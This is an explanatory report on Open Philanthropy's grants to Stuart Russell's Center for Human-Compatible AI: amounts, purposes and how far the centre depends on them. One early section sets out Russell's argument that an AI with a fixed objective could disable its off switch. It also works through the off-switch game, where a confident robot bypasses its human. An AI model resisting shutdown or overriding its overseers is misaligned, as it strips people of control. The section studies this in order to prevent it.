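# Open Philanthropy's Grants to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI

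## Who are Stuart Russell, CHAI and Open Philanthropy?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known academics to warn that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre that studies how to build machines that act on what people want. CHAI launched with $5.56 million from Open Philanthropy, which later gave about $12 million more. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Part of that movement considers an AI catastrophe one of the world's top problems. Critics of Russell cite the grants as a reason to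 discount what he says about AI, while his defenders consider them largely irrelevant.

### Russell and his warning

Russell studied physics at Oxford and computer science at Stanford, and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book. Much of his technical work concerns how a machine should decide when it lacks the time or computing power to find the best action, and how a program can infer someone's goals from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). He also developed a monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He directs a second Berkeley centre, on ethics and science, and is working to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Stuart Russell*,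 a profile from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School.

He set out his warning for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that researchers build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and then making it better at achieving that objective. Because people cannot write down everything they care about, he argues, a machine much more capable than they are could do catastrophic harm while pursuing the objective they gave it, and could stop them from switching it off.

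Russell illustrates the risks of AI with everyday examples. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the launch of CHAI, retells two of them. In one, a machine told to make paperclips turns the planet into a junkyard of paperclips. In the other, a machine told to clean the bathroom uses a white dress to do it, because nobody told it that the dress was worth more than a clean floor. Neither machine needs to be conscious or malicious, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* makes the same point about the danger in general.

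In this field, an existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The second part matters for Russell. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* traces this broader definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 counted drastic damage to humanity's future potential as existential even if people survive. A world in which machines look after people who can no longer overrule them would therefore count as existential.

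### What CHAI studies

CHAI opened in August 2016 under Russell, with colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Most were computer scientists, and one, Tom Griffiths, was a psychologist. Open Philanthropy's write-up of the launch grant lists topics the centre might study, including how machines could learn human values from text and video, objectives that contain partly defined words such as "health" and "death", and how to interpret people's inconsistency.

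These topics are based on a proposal to stop giving machines fixed objectives. Russell's version has three principles, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers call the mathematical version an assistance game. In it, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's payoff, but the machine has to learn what that payoff is.

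A robot with a fixed goal, for example, has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. As Russell has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyzes what changes when the robot is unsure of the goal. The robot has a plan, and it can bypass the human and go ahead, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

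For example, suppose the robot plans to fetch its owner a coffee. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the coffee would be worth 10 points to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would do her 10 points of harm, perhaps because she is about to go to bed.

- If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, and she always chooses correctly, she allows the coffee when it is good for her and presses the switch when it is not. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

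Waiting is better by 4 points. In general, if *U* is the plan's value to the human, the gain from leaving her in charge is E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0), where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. This follows from an old result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average, since whether she switches the robot off is information about what she wants.

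The result depends on conditions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues spell out. If the owner chose wrongly four times in ten whatever the stakes, waiting for her in the coffee example would be worth only 2, the same as going ahead, and if she made any more mistakes the robot would do better to ignore her. A robot that is sure of the goal also gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects her to make mistakes, it has a reason to bypass her. Sometimes bypassing the human is right. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. But the danger Russell began with is a machine that bypasses an adult when it is confident and mistaken.

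The game also assumes that engineers have already built a machine whose goal is the human's benefit, and it includes no method for building one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present it as an abstract model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and later authors have questioned its setup. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, for instance, recasts the problem in more standard game theory.

Anyone who knows some probability theory can check a theorem of this kind without knowing who paid for it. Russell's public warnings are harder to check because they rest partly on his judgement of how capable machines will become and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Most listeners have to take that judgement on trust, which is why people began to argue about where CHAI's money came from.

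### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* dates the beginning to 2011, when Tuna and Moskovitz were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted advice on how to use it. GiveWell started a side project for them, GiveWell Labs, which could look into any cause. The project was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became a separate company in June 2017. The grant that launched CHAI therefore dates from the GiveWell years. The two organisations stayed close after the split. According to the current version of a page first published after it (GiveWell, 2017), Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Open Philanthropy's.

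The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that the Open Philanthropy Project had "awarded" it a grant, but "recommended", the word Open Philanthropy used, is more exact. Open Philanthropy's staff find and investigate potential grantees and decide what to propose, and a legally separate body then pays. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the new company would employ staff but would not make grants directly. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the payer is typically a donor-advised fund (an account inside a public charity whose donors advise on where the money goes) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money in that account. Good Ventures sometimes pays instead.

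The separation puts very little distance between the donors and the grants. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on the recommendations, and Tuna and Moskovitz both sit on the boards that govern the people who write them. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organisation as having worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Describing CHAI as a recipient of Moskovitz and Tuna's money is right in substance, whichever account the money came from.

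Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, and that it wanted the new name to show that it now advised other donors too. According to an account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors had contributed more than $300 million over the previous two years, mostly for global health. Earlier grants, including the one that launched CHAI, were made under the name Open Philanthropy.

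### How AI became a priority

Effective altruists try to find where money or work would help the most by comparing causes instead of following personal attachments. Many fund malaria prevention or campaigns against factory farming. Others conclude that a disaster affecting everyone, and every later generation, deserves attention even if its probability is low, and this reasoning leads part of the movement to AI. Open Philanthropy is best understood as a funder close to the movement that supports a wide range of causes. It has paid for vaccine trials and housing reform as well as AI safety, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the things it funds.

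On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority that year. He was thinking of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He made a fuller case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that such AI would arrive within 20 years. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, since he expected people to take measures against it, but that the stakes were large enough to matter anyway. He also thought that few funders were working on the problem and that useful research could begin at once.

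Karnofsky observed that most organisations then working on the risk had connections to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. He wanted leading AI researchers to play leading roles and named academic centres as one thing Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy made its grant to CHAI, at Berkeley, that August.

Karnofsky also listed reservations, one of which anticipates the later criticism of Russell. He feared that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber", in which their closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced their view of the risk. As a partial remedy, they sought out sceptics among AI researchers, asking for 35 conversations and holding 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but this was a weak test because a few well-known researchers whom Karnofsky thought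 likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

The push seems to have come more from the staff than from the donors. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna said that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health. She trusted the people closest to the subject and was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety, but she did not fully share their urgency until she had watched the technology advance for some years.

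### What "disinterested" could mean

A disinterested expert has no stake that could bias his or her judgement, but people who argue about Russell can mean at least three things by "disinterested".

**No personal profit.** On this reading, a scientist has an interest only if holding an opinion makes them richer, through fees, shares or a salary that depends on it. A grant to a university for students, postdoctoral researchers and workshops does not by itself make a professor richer, so someone using this definition can see no interest in even a large research grant.

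A scientist may receive no money personally from a funder and still lead a centre that would shrink or close if that funder withdrew. Because staff jobs and student stipends depend on the centre, its director has reason to keep the funder content. In its 2016 grant write-up, Open Philanthropy said its staff understood that Russell would not plan to announce a new centre of this kind without substantial additional funding. The centre's accounts would be needed to determine how much it has depended on Open Philanthropy since then.

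**No allegiance.** The worry here is loyalty to a cause or a circle of people, which can exist without payment. An unpaid volunteer can be too committed to a movement to notice evidence against it, and a researcher can take a movement's grant and still think its ideas are foolish.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings. A defender says that Russell does not profit from the grants, and a critic replies that effective altruists paid for his centre. Both can be true, because the defender is talking about income and the critic about dependence or allegiance. Pay records would settle the charge of profit, budgets and alternative funders the charge of dependence, and what Russell said and whom he worked with before any grant arrived the charge of allegiance.

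The meanings also differ in how many experts would pass. Personal profit is a lenient test, which even the director of an institute funded entirely by one company could pass if paid a fixed salary. Nearly everyone worth listening to would fail a strict test of allegiance, since people who have studied a danger for years usually have a view about it and know others who share that view. A critic who applies the strict test to Russell also has to apply it to the experts who dismiss his warnings, many of whom have commitments too.

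## How much did Open Philanthropy give, and what did it pay for?

Between 2016 and 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to UC Berkeley for CHAI, totaling $17,710,796. It also recommended about $3 million for CHAI's work through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for university research groups. Another $17,000 was recommended to promote Russell's book. The table lists the grants to the university first, then the money through BERI, then the book grant.

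| Date of award | Amount | Term | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | UC Berkeley | Launch of CHAI |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | UC Berkeley | Research by CHAI's graduate students and postdocs |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | UC Berkeley | Renewal of the 2016 grant, with more research and student training |
| **Direct grants** | **$17,710,796** | | | |
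| July 2017 | $403,890 | None given | BERI | Contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, and BERI's own core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | None given | BERI | Machine learning engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | 2 years | BERI | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | None given | BERI | A computing cluster for CHAI and a part-time administrator to help run it |
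| After February 2022 | $500,000 | 2 years | BERI | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns |
| **Through BERI** | **$2,985,050** | | | |
| November 2019 or later | $17,000 | None given | Press Shop | Publicity for *Human Compatible* |

The basic figures are well supported. Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's write-ups of the two large grants before publication, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced the same amount for the first grant. The dates are when the grants were awarded, so spending may have begun somewhat later.

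### The grants to the university

Open Philanthropy meant the 2016 grant to create a field of research as much as to produce particular findings. It expected a centre at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It also hoped that people already working on AI safety could spend more time on it, and that the work would become an accepted part of machine learning. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that successful funders very often paid for new centres. They chose a five-year term partly because they thought secure funding would help Russell recruit.

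Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Spread evenly, the grant came to $1,111,110 a year, which is between 56 and 74 per cent of the first-year estimate and about 16 per cent of the later one.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. At $2 million a year, the grant would have lasted less than three years, so the centre would have needed other donors or more money from Open Philanthropy to keep spending at that rate.

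Open Philanthropy made a small additional grant in November 2019. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, it supplemented the launch money and paid for research by graduate students and postdocs. The renewal of January 2021 was much larger, averaging $2,391,049 a year, a little more than twice the annual rate of the first grant. Open Philanthropy said that the longer commitment and increased funding would let CHAI expand its research and student training.

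Most of this money probably paid for people. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors from around the time of the renewal, reported that CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students in the 2020–21 academic year and usually hosted about seven interns a year. CHAI's leaders counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff.

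The renewal's annual amount would cover about $96,000 for each of 25 students if none of it went to postdocs, staff or events. CHAI's annual workshop in May 2019 had 85 attendees at an estimated $1,000 each, or about $85,000, a small cost compared with the students.

These headcounts cover the whole centre, including whatever other donors paid for, so they cannot show which students Open Philanthropy supported. Founders Pledge's praise for the research needs more caution than its headcounts, because its recommendation is closer to Open Philanthropy's own opinion than to an outside evaluation. Founders Pledge relied on the work of Open Philanthropy's staff and deferred on the growth of the field to Daniel Dewey, who had investigated several of these grants for Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge itself.

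Founders Pledge singles out cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for the assistance game described above, as one of CHAI's achievements. But it dates the paper to 9 June 2016, before CHAI opened and Open Philanthropy announced its grant in late August. The grant therefore did not pay for the original idea, though it could have paid for the many later papers that developed it.

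### The money that went through BERI

Five more grants for work at CHAI went to BERI instead of the university, and BERI spent the money on CHAI's behalf.

When it made the first of these grants, Open Philanthropy said it used this arrangement because academic institutions often found it difficult to spend money flexibly. A university research group that wants a programmer for four months may have to create a post, advertise it and wait. BERI, a nonprofit, could hire the programmer as a contractor to work for CHAI. It had already helped CHAI with its website and events, and Open Philanthropy mentioned research engineers, software developers and research illustrators as people BERI might hire next.

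The grants grew more technical over time. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* describes a January 2019 grant of $250,000 for machine learning research engineers dedicated to CHAI. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy had concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $705,000, partly to keep paying researchers whom BERI had hired. With the $200,000 that went to the university, CHAI's total for that month was $905,000, more than three quarters of it through BERI.

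The largest BERI grant was $1,126,160, which Good Ventures describes as funding for an in-house computing cluster, other computing resources and a part-time system administrator. Open Philanthropy calls this grant its "February 2022 support" in its later description of the internships grant, so someone compiling a list from both descriptions could easily count it twice.

The amount of the internships grant is less settled than the others. Some accounts say that Open Philanthropy later raised it from $500,000 to $1,050,000. But Open Philanthropy still listed the amount as $500,000 in April 2025, as did Good Ventures' page on the CHAI internships, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, in September 2025. A later increase is possible, and Open Philanthropy had already raised the 2021 grant partway through its term. The totals below use the lower amount, which is safer without confirmation from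 the funder.

Whether the BERI money counts as money for CHAI depends on the purpose of counting. CHAI did not receive it or control the account, and some of the 2017 grant paid for BERI's core staff, who Open Philanthropy thought might go on to serve other groups too. But the money also paid for engineers dedicated to CHAI, a cluster built for CHAI and stipends for CHAI's interns, which the centre would otherwise have had to pay for or do without. Leaving these out understates how much the centre has benefited from Open Philanthropy by roughly $3 million.

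### The publicity for *Human Compatible*

The smallest grant on the list, and in some ways the most awkward for Russell, is the $17,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to Press Shop, a publicity firm, for expenses related to publicizing *Human Compatible*. Neither Russell nor CHAI received the money.

Russell still benefited from this grant. Publicity sells books, and authors normally earn royalties on sales, so it is the only grant in the table that could have raised his personal income fairly directly. The amount was probably small. If the campaign sold an extra 1,000 copies and he earned $3 on each (both numbers are only for illustration), he would have made $3,000. The publisher would have gained too. Russell probably benefited more from reaching a wider audience, which also suited Open Philanthropy because the book is about the AI risks it was trying to reduce.

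Open Philanthropy described the grant as following its November 2019 support for CHAI, so it made the award that month at the earliest. *Human Compatible* had come out in October 2019, so the grant cannot have changed anything in the book. Founders Pledge lists a BBC interview on 7 October and an adapted extract in the New York Times the next day, and the money may have repaid costs from that first round of publicity or paid for later promotion. The grant does show that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay to spread Russell's warnings as well as to support his centre's research, so a defence of the money as only for science is incomplete.

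### Why published totals differ

Open Philanthropy originally listed its 2021 grant to CHAI at $11,355,246 and updated the figure to $11,955,246 in April 2024, an increase of $600,000, or about 5 per cent. It gave the date of the change but no reason. It may have added money or corrected an earlier entry. If it added money, the extra $600,000 was in effect a new grant to CHAI in the fourth year of the grant's term, although it does not appear as one in any list.

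Totals compiled before the change are therefore lower. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page on effective altruism's main discussion site, says that CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy as of June 2022. This matches the direct grants at the original amount:

$5,555,550 + $200,000 + $11,355,246 = $17,110,796

It also leaves out the BERI grants. Open Philanthropy had recommended four of them, worth $2,485,050, by June 2022, and including them would have brought the total to about $19.6 million.

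With the current amount for the 2021 grant, the low total, which counts only direct grants, is

$5,555,550 + $200,000 + $11,955,246 = $17,710,796

The high total adds the BERI grants made for CHAI and the publicity for Russell's book:

$17,710,796 + $2,985,050 + $17,000 = $20,712,846

Open Philanthropy paid Berkeley about $17.7 million for CHAI. Everything it is known to have recommended for the centre or for Russell's book totals about $20.7 million. CHAI's 2016 announcement gives the figure for the launch grant alone, which is less than a third of the $17.7 million. The often-repeated "$12 million more" refers to the second and third direct grants, which total $12,155,246.

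The high total could rise a little further if it also included BERI's general support, meaning money for the organisation as a whole. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support* lists $150,000 in January 2020 and names CHAI as one of the groups BERI worked with, but the money was to help BERI start new collaborations. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support (2022)* lists another $100,000 and again names CHAI. No published figure shows how much of this $250,000 helped CHAI, and the 2020 grant was aimed mostly at other groups, so the money is better left out. Adding all of it and the unconfirmed $550,000 for internships would bring the total to $21,512,846.

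Lists organised by university can mix CHAI's grants with others, because Open Philanthropy has funded other people at Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's students to work on machine learning topics, including how machines learn human values. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records $775,000 in February 2025 for the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators.

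Dragan's grant is harder to classify. She belonged to CHAI, and her lab works on machines that can cooperate with people, which is close to CHAI's subject. But Open Philanthropy made the grant to her lab and did not mention CHAI or Russell in describing it. Neither total includes it, because that would mean treating any money for a colleague's separate project as money for Russell.

Readers can also count a single grant twice because Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each publish a page for it. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* and Open Philanthropy's page both describe the same $11,955,246 grant.

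### The average per year

If the 2021 grant's five years ran from the date of the award, they ended in January 2026, nine years and five months after August 2016. Over that period, the direct grants average about $1.9 million a year and the high total about $2.2 million. If Berkeley instead spent the two large grants one after the other, over a full ten years, the direct average is closer to $1.8 million.

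The first grant was worth $1.1 million a year and the second $2.4 million. During the second, Open Philanthropy also paid for the cluster and the internships. If that extra money was spent within the same five years, its support after January 2021 averaged about $2.7 million a year, well below the $7 million a year that Russell had thought a fully funded centre could eventually spend.

### Was the 2021 grant renewed?

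There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, renewed the grant. Its list of recent AI grants as of November 2025 included no new award to CHAI. The list did include grants for other Berkeley work: one to Dragan's lab, $59,400 to BERI for the same lab, and $100,000 for a training course in finding flaws in AI systems.

Open Philanthropy renewed the 2016 grant in January 2021, seven months before its five years were up. With the same lead time, it would have renewed the 2021 grant in about June 2025, and that renewal would probably have been on the November list.

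The lack of a newer grant on the list is weak evidence that the support ended. The list dates from two months before the 2021 grant's term was due to finish, funders often publish awards some months after making them, and Coefficient Giving may make grants that it never publishes. Berkeley may also still have unspent grant money in 2026, since universities can often arrange to use a grant after its original end date. The last direct grant to CHAI on record dates from January 2021, and its original term has run out.

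## How far do the centre and Russell himself depend on this money?

CHAI has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of the centre's known income. Russell depends on the grants much less, because Berkeley employs him as a tenured professor and would keep paying him if CHAI closed. The grants allow him to run a large research group.

### The alternatives in 2016

Before the launch, Russell had about $2.1 million for his own research and his students. According to Open Philanthropy, it came from three sources:

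- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology
- about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military
- about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, spread over ten years

Russell had already committed most of his other funding or soon would. The largest of these grants, from Leverhulme, came to $150,000 a year, enough for one or two doctoral students. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the launch, named Open Philanthropy as the centre's primary funder and the institute and DARPA as others. Those two awards were probably the ones on Open Philanthropy's list, which supported research Russell was already doing. If so, Open Philanthropy's grant was the only sizeable new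 money for the centre.

Russell had also applied for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research. That would have been $700,000 to $1 million a year, somewhat less than Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy thought these NSF grants were very competitive and set the size of its own grant without waiting for the decision. It knew of no other funder that would consider giving the centre substantial money in the near future.

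Open Philanthropy's account of why CHAI needed its money is believable, because Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication and Russell's other grants were small by comparison. Still, funders like to think that their money makes a difference. Without Open Philanthropy, there would probably have been no centre in 2016, or a much smaller one.

Without the grants, the research would probably have continued on a smaller scale. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists a graduate course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Anca Dragan taught in spring 2016, months before CHAI opened.

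### Later donors

The next largest known donor to CHAI is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances organisations working on humanity's long-term prospects. CHAI (2020) announced that the fund had given the centre $799,000 and had given BERI another $247,000 for its work with CHAI. Together these gifts equalled a little over five months of funding from Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant. The EA Forum lists a slightly lower total from the fund to CHAI, nearly $780,000, and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which collects donations and passes them on as grants.

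Small donors gave far less. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) records $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 through the centre's online donation page. The total, $20,076, equals about three days of funding from the 2021 grant.

CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, with NSF money. *Progress Report* (Russell 2023) gives the attendance as 51. If the workshop cost about $1,000 per person, as CHAI's 2019 workshop did, the total was around $51,000.

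No AI company appears among the donors with published amounts. This is weak evidence that no company gave, because the list contains only gifts that CHAI or a donor chose to announce.

Most of CHAI's known donors, including Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, support work on long-term or large-scale risks. DARPA, the Leverhulme Trust and the NSF fund research more generally, but they gave much less. CHAI therefore depends even more on donors who worry about the future of AI than on Open Philanthropy alone, and replacing one such donor with another would not reduce that dependence.

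### Open Philanthropy's share

CHAI's progress reports of 2020, 2022 and 2023 contain no budget. In 2020 Russell described the centre's primary support as gifts from organisations and individuals. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) and the 2023 report both use the phrase "gifts from independent donors". The donors are legally independent of CHAI, but the phrase omits that one of them had given most of the money.

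One way to estimate the share is to add up the published gifts.

| What the estimate counts | Open Philanthropy | Other known funders | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to CHAI at Berkeley, at full value | $17.7 million | $0.9 million | 95% |
| The same, plus money through BERI | $20.7 million | $1.2 million | 95% |
| Gifts to CHAI at Berkeley, for the period to June 2022 | $9.0 million | $0.9 million | 91% |
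| The same, plus Russell's earlier research grants | $9.0 million | $2.5 million | 78% |

The $0.9 million is the sum of the gifts above that went to CHAI itself:

$799,000 + $120,000 + $20,076 = $939,076

The first two estimates are too high, because they count Open Philanthropy's money up to 2026 and everyone else's only up to 2022. The third corrects this by counting the first two direct grants in full and 17 of the 60 months of the 2021 grant, at its original amount:

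$5,555,550 + $200,000 + (17 ÷ 60 × $11,355,246) ≈ $8,970,000

The fourth estimate adds $1,520,000 from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA grants and six years of the Leverhulme money. It probably understates Open Philanthropy's share, since Russell won those grants before the centre existed.

Costs give a lower figure. In 2020 CHAI had about 25 doctoral students, about five other graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff. Suppose that a student costs $90,000 a year, a postdoc $110,000, a member of staff $120,000 and the annual workshop $200,000. These prices are guesses, but they are plausible for a Californian university:

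(25 × $90,000) + (5 × $110,000) + (5 × $120,000) + $200,000 = $3,600,000

That is about half of what Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant averaged $2.4 million a year, or two thirds of it.

The other third could have come from several places. Some students bring their own funding, such as the fellowship the Hertz Foundation gave Alyssa Li Dayan, one of Russell's doctoral students. Others earn part of their stipend by teaching. CHAI's professors also hold their own research grants, which may pay some of the students who count as CHAI members. CHAI may also have received large unannounced gifts.

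The headcount adds some uncertainty too, because the 2022 report repeats the 2020 figures word for word. It still refers to the centre's "first four years", although CHAI was by then more than five years old and had added students.

Open Philanthropy probably provided between two thirds and nine tenths of CHAI's outside money in its first six years. Even at the low end, losing that money would have forced CHAI to cut most of its students or quickly find another major donor. Neither method counts what Berkeley contributes, such as the professors' salaries and space in the university's AI research laboratory.

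### CHAI's finances since 2023

CHAI grew while the 2021 grant lasted. In the year to April 2023 it added three postdocs, two graduate students and four affiliated professors, and it hired a senior scientist and a policy fellow full time in spring 2022. More than 200 people attended its workshop in June 2023. Growth like this makes a centre more dependent on its main donor, because it has to raise money for the salaries every year.

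Much less is public about the years since. In August 2026, the progress report on CHAI's website was still the one from May 2023. No renewal of the 2021 grant is known.

If CHAI had to rely on its other known donors, it would shrink drastically. Their gifts to the centre averaged about $160,000 a year up to June 2022, enough to fund one or two doctoral students.

CHAI may have found new funders. Public concern about AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Russell reported hundreds of invited talks and media appearances in the year to April 2023. CHAI is now well known and its subject is in the news, so it should find it easier to raise money than it did before it opened in 2016. Its size over the next few years will be better evidence of its dependence on Open Philanthropy than any estimate from old gifts. If it keeps about 25 doctoral students without Open Philanthropy's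 money, it depended on that money less than the published gifts suggest.

### Russell's post and pay

Russell joined the Berkeley faculty 30 years before CHAI opened. He has tenure, so the university can dismiss him only for good cause and after offering him a hearing. A donor who disliked his opinions could stop giving to CHAI but could not remove him from his post.

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant, Russell already held an endowed chair, the Smith-Zadeh professorship in engineering. The university invests a one-time gift from donors, and the income supports whoever holds the chair. Open Philanthropy has no control over that income. After four decades on the faculty, Russell would also have a university pension if he retired.

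Berkeley is a public university and pays its professors' regular salaries mainly from state funding and tuition fees. The University of California publishes each professor's pay by name every year. The figures separate regular pay from other pay but do not identify the grant or fund that paid for either, so they cannot show whether Open Philanthropy's money reached Russell.

Some of the money could have reached Russell through summer pay. Berkeley pays most professors for nine months of work and lets them earn up to three more months' salary from research money in the summer. If a professor's nine-month salary were $270,000, for example, summer pay could add $90,000. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the CHAI grants do not divide the money between salaries, stipends and other costs, so they don't show whether any of it paid Russell for summer research.

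Even if Russell drew the maximum every year from this one source, losing it would cost him a quarter of his university pay. He also has income that does not depend on CHAI, including royalties from his textbook and his fee as an expert witness in *Musk v. OpenAI*. He easily meets the narrowest definition of "disinterested", which is that he does not need the funder's money to live on.

### Gifts, sponsored research and disclosure

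American universities receive outside research funding as either gifts or sponsored awards, and the type affects how much control the funder has.

A sponsored award is a contract in which the university promises to do particular work within a budget and a set period. The university usually has to report on the results and account for the spending, and the sponsor may negotiate rights over inventions. With a gift, the donor can name a purpose, such as a centre or a subject, but cannot demand particular research in return, and the university has more freedom in spending the money. Universities usually keep a smaller share of gifts than of sponsored awards for overheads such as buildings and administration.

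Most of CHAI's known donations are handled as gifts. CHAI asks donors on its *Donate* page to make cheques payable to the UC Berkeley Foundation, the nonprofit that receives gifts for the campus, and the $799,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund went to the same foundation. Berkeley probably treats Open Philanthropy's grants as gifts too, since Russell has described CHAI's primary support as gifts and Open Philanthropy is by far its largest donor.

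If so, Open Philanthropy had little formal control over the research once it had paid. But it made its gifts for five years at a time and could decline to make the next one. After the 2021 renewal, CHAI had good reason to want another, so its researchers may still have wanted to please the donor during the grant.

California's disclosure rules cover a separate issue, a researcher's personal stake in a sponsor. The lead researcher on a project at a public university must disclose financial ties to a private sponsor on a form known as the 700-U. The rule applies to sponsored research and to gifts earmarked for a particular researcher or project. Researchers must report, among other things, income of $500 or more from the sponsor, investments in it of $2,000 or more, and any position as a director, consultant or employee. If there is anything to report, a committee reviews the case. The forms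 are public records.

This rule would catch a professor who owned shares in a company paying for tests of its product. It is less useful for CHAI. Open Philanthropy sells nothing, so Russell could not own shares whose value his findings might raise. The legal payer is often a separate body, so a professor could truthfully report no ties to it while having ties to the people who recommended the grant. California also exempts certain nonprofit sponsors. Even the $17,000 for publicizing *Human Compatible* probably would not have counted as income to Russell, because it went to a publicity firm.

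A blank form would therefore show only that Russell had no reportable financial tie to the payer, not how many students his centre could support without the payer's money.

### What Russell would lose

If the grants ended, the centre's heaviest loss would be its people. Six new doctoral students joined CHAI in autumn 2020 to study with Russell and Dragan. A doctorate in computer science usually takes five years or more, so a supervisor who accepts a student needs funding that lasts as long. Losing a major grant halfway through would mean finding other support for students who had moved to Berkeley to work on this subject. That is probably a stronger pressure on a conscientious supervisor than losing some summer pay.

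CHAI's students have good alternatives, which reduces the pressure somewhat. Of the six who finished between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, some went to universities such as MIT and Stanford and others to companies such as DeepMind. Staff whose jobs exist only because of the centre are more exposed, as are the engineers BERI hired to work for it.

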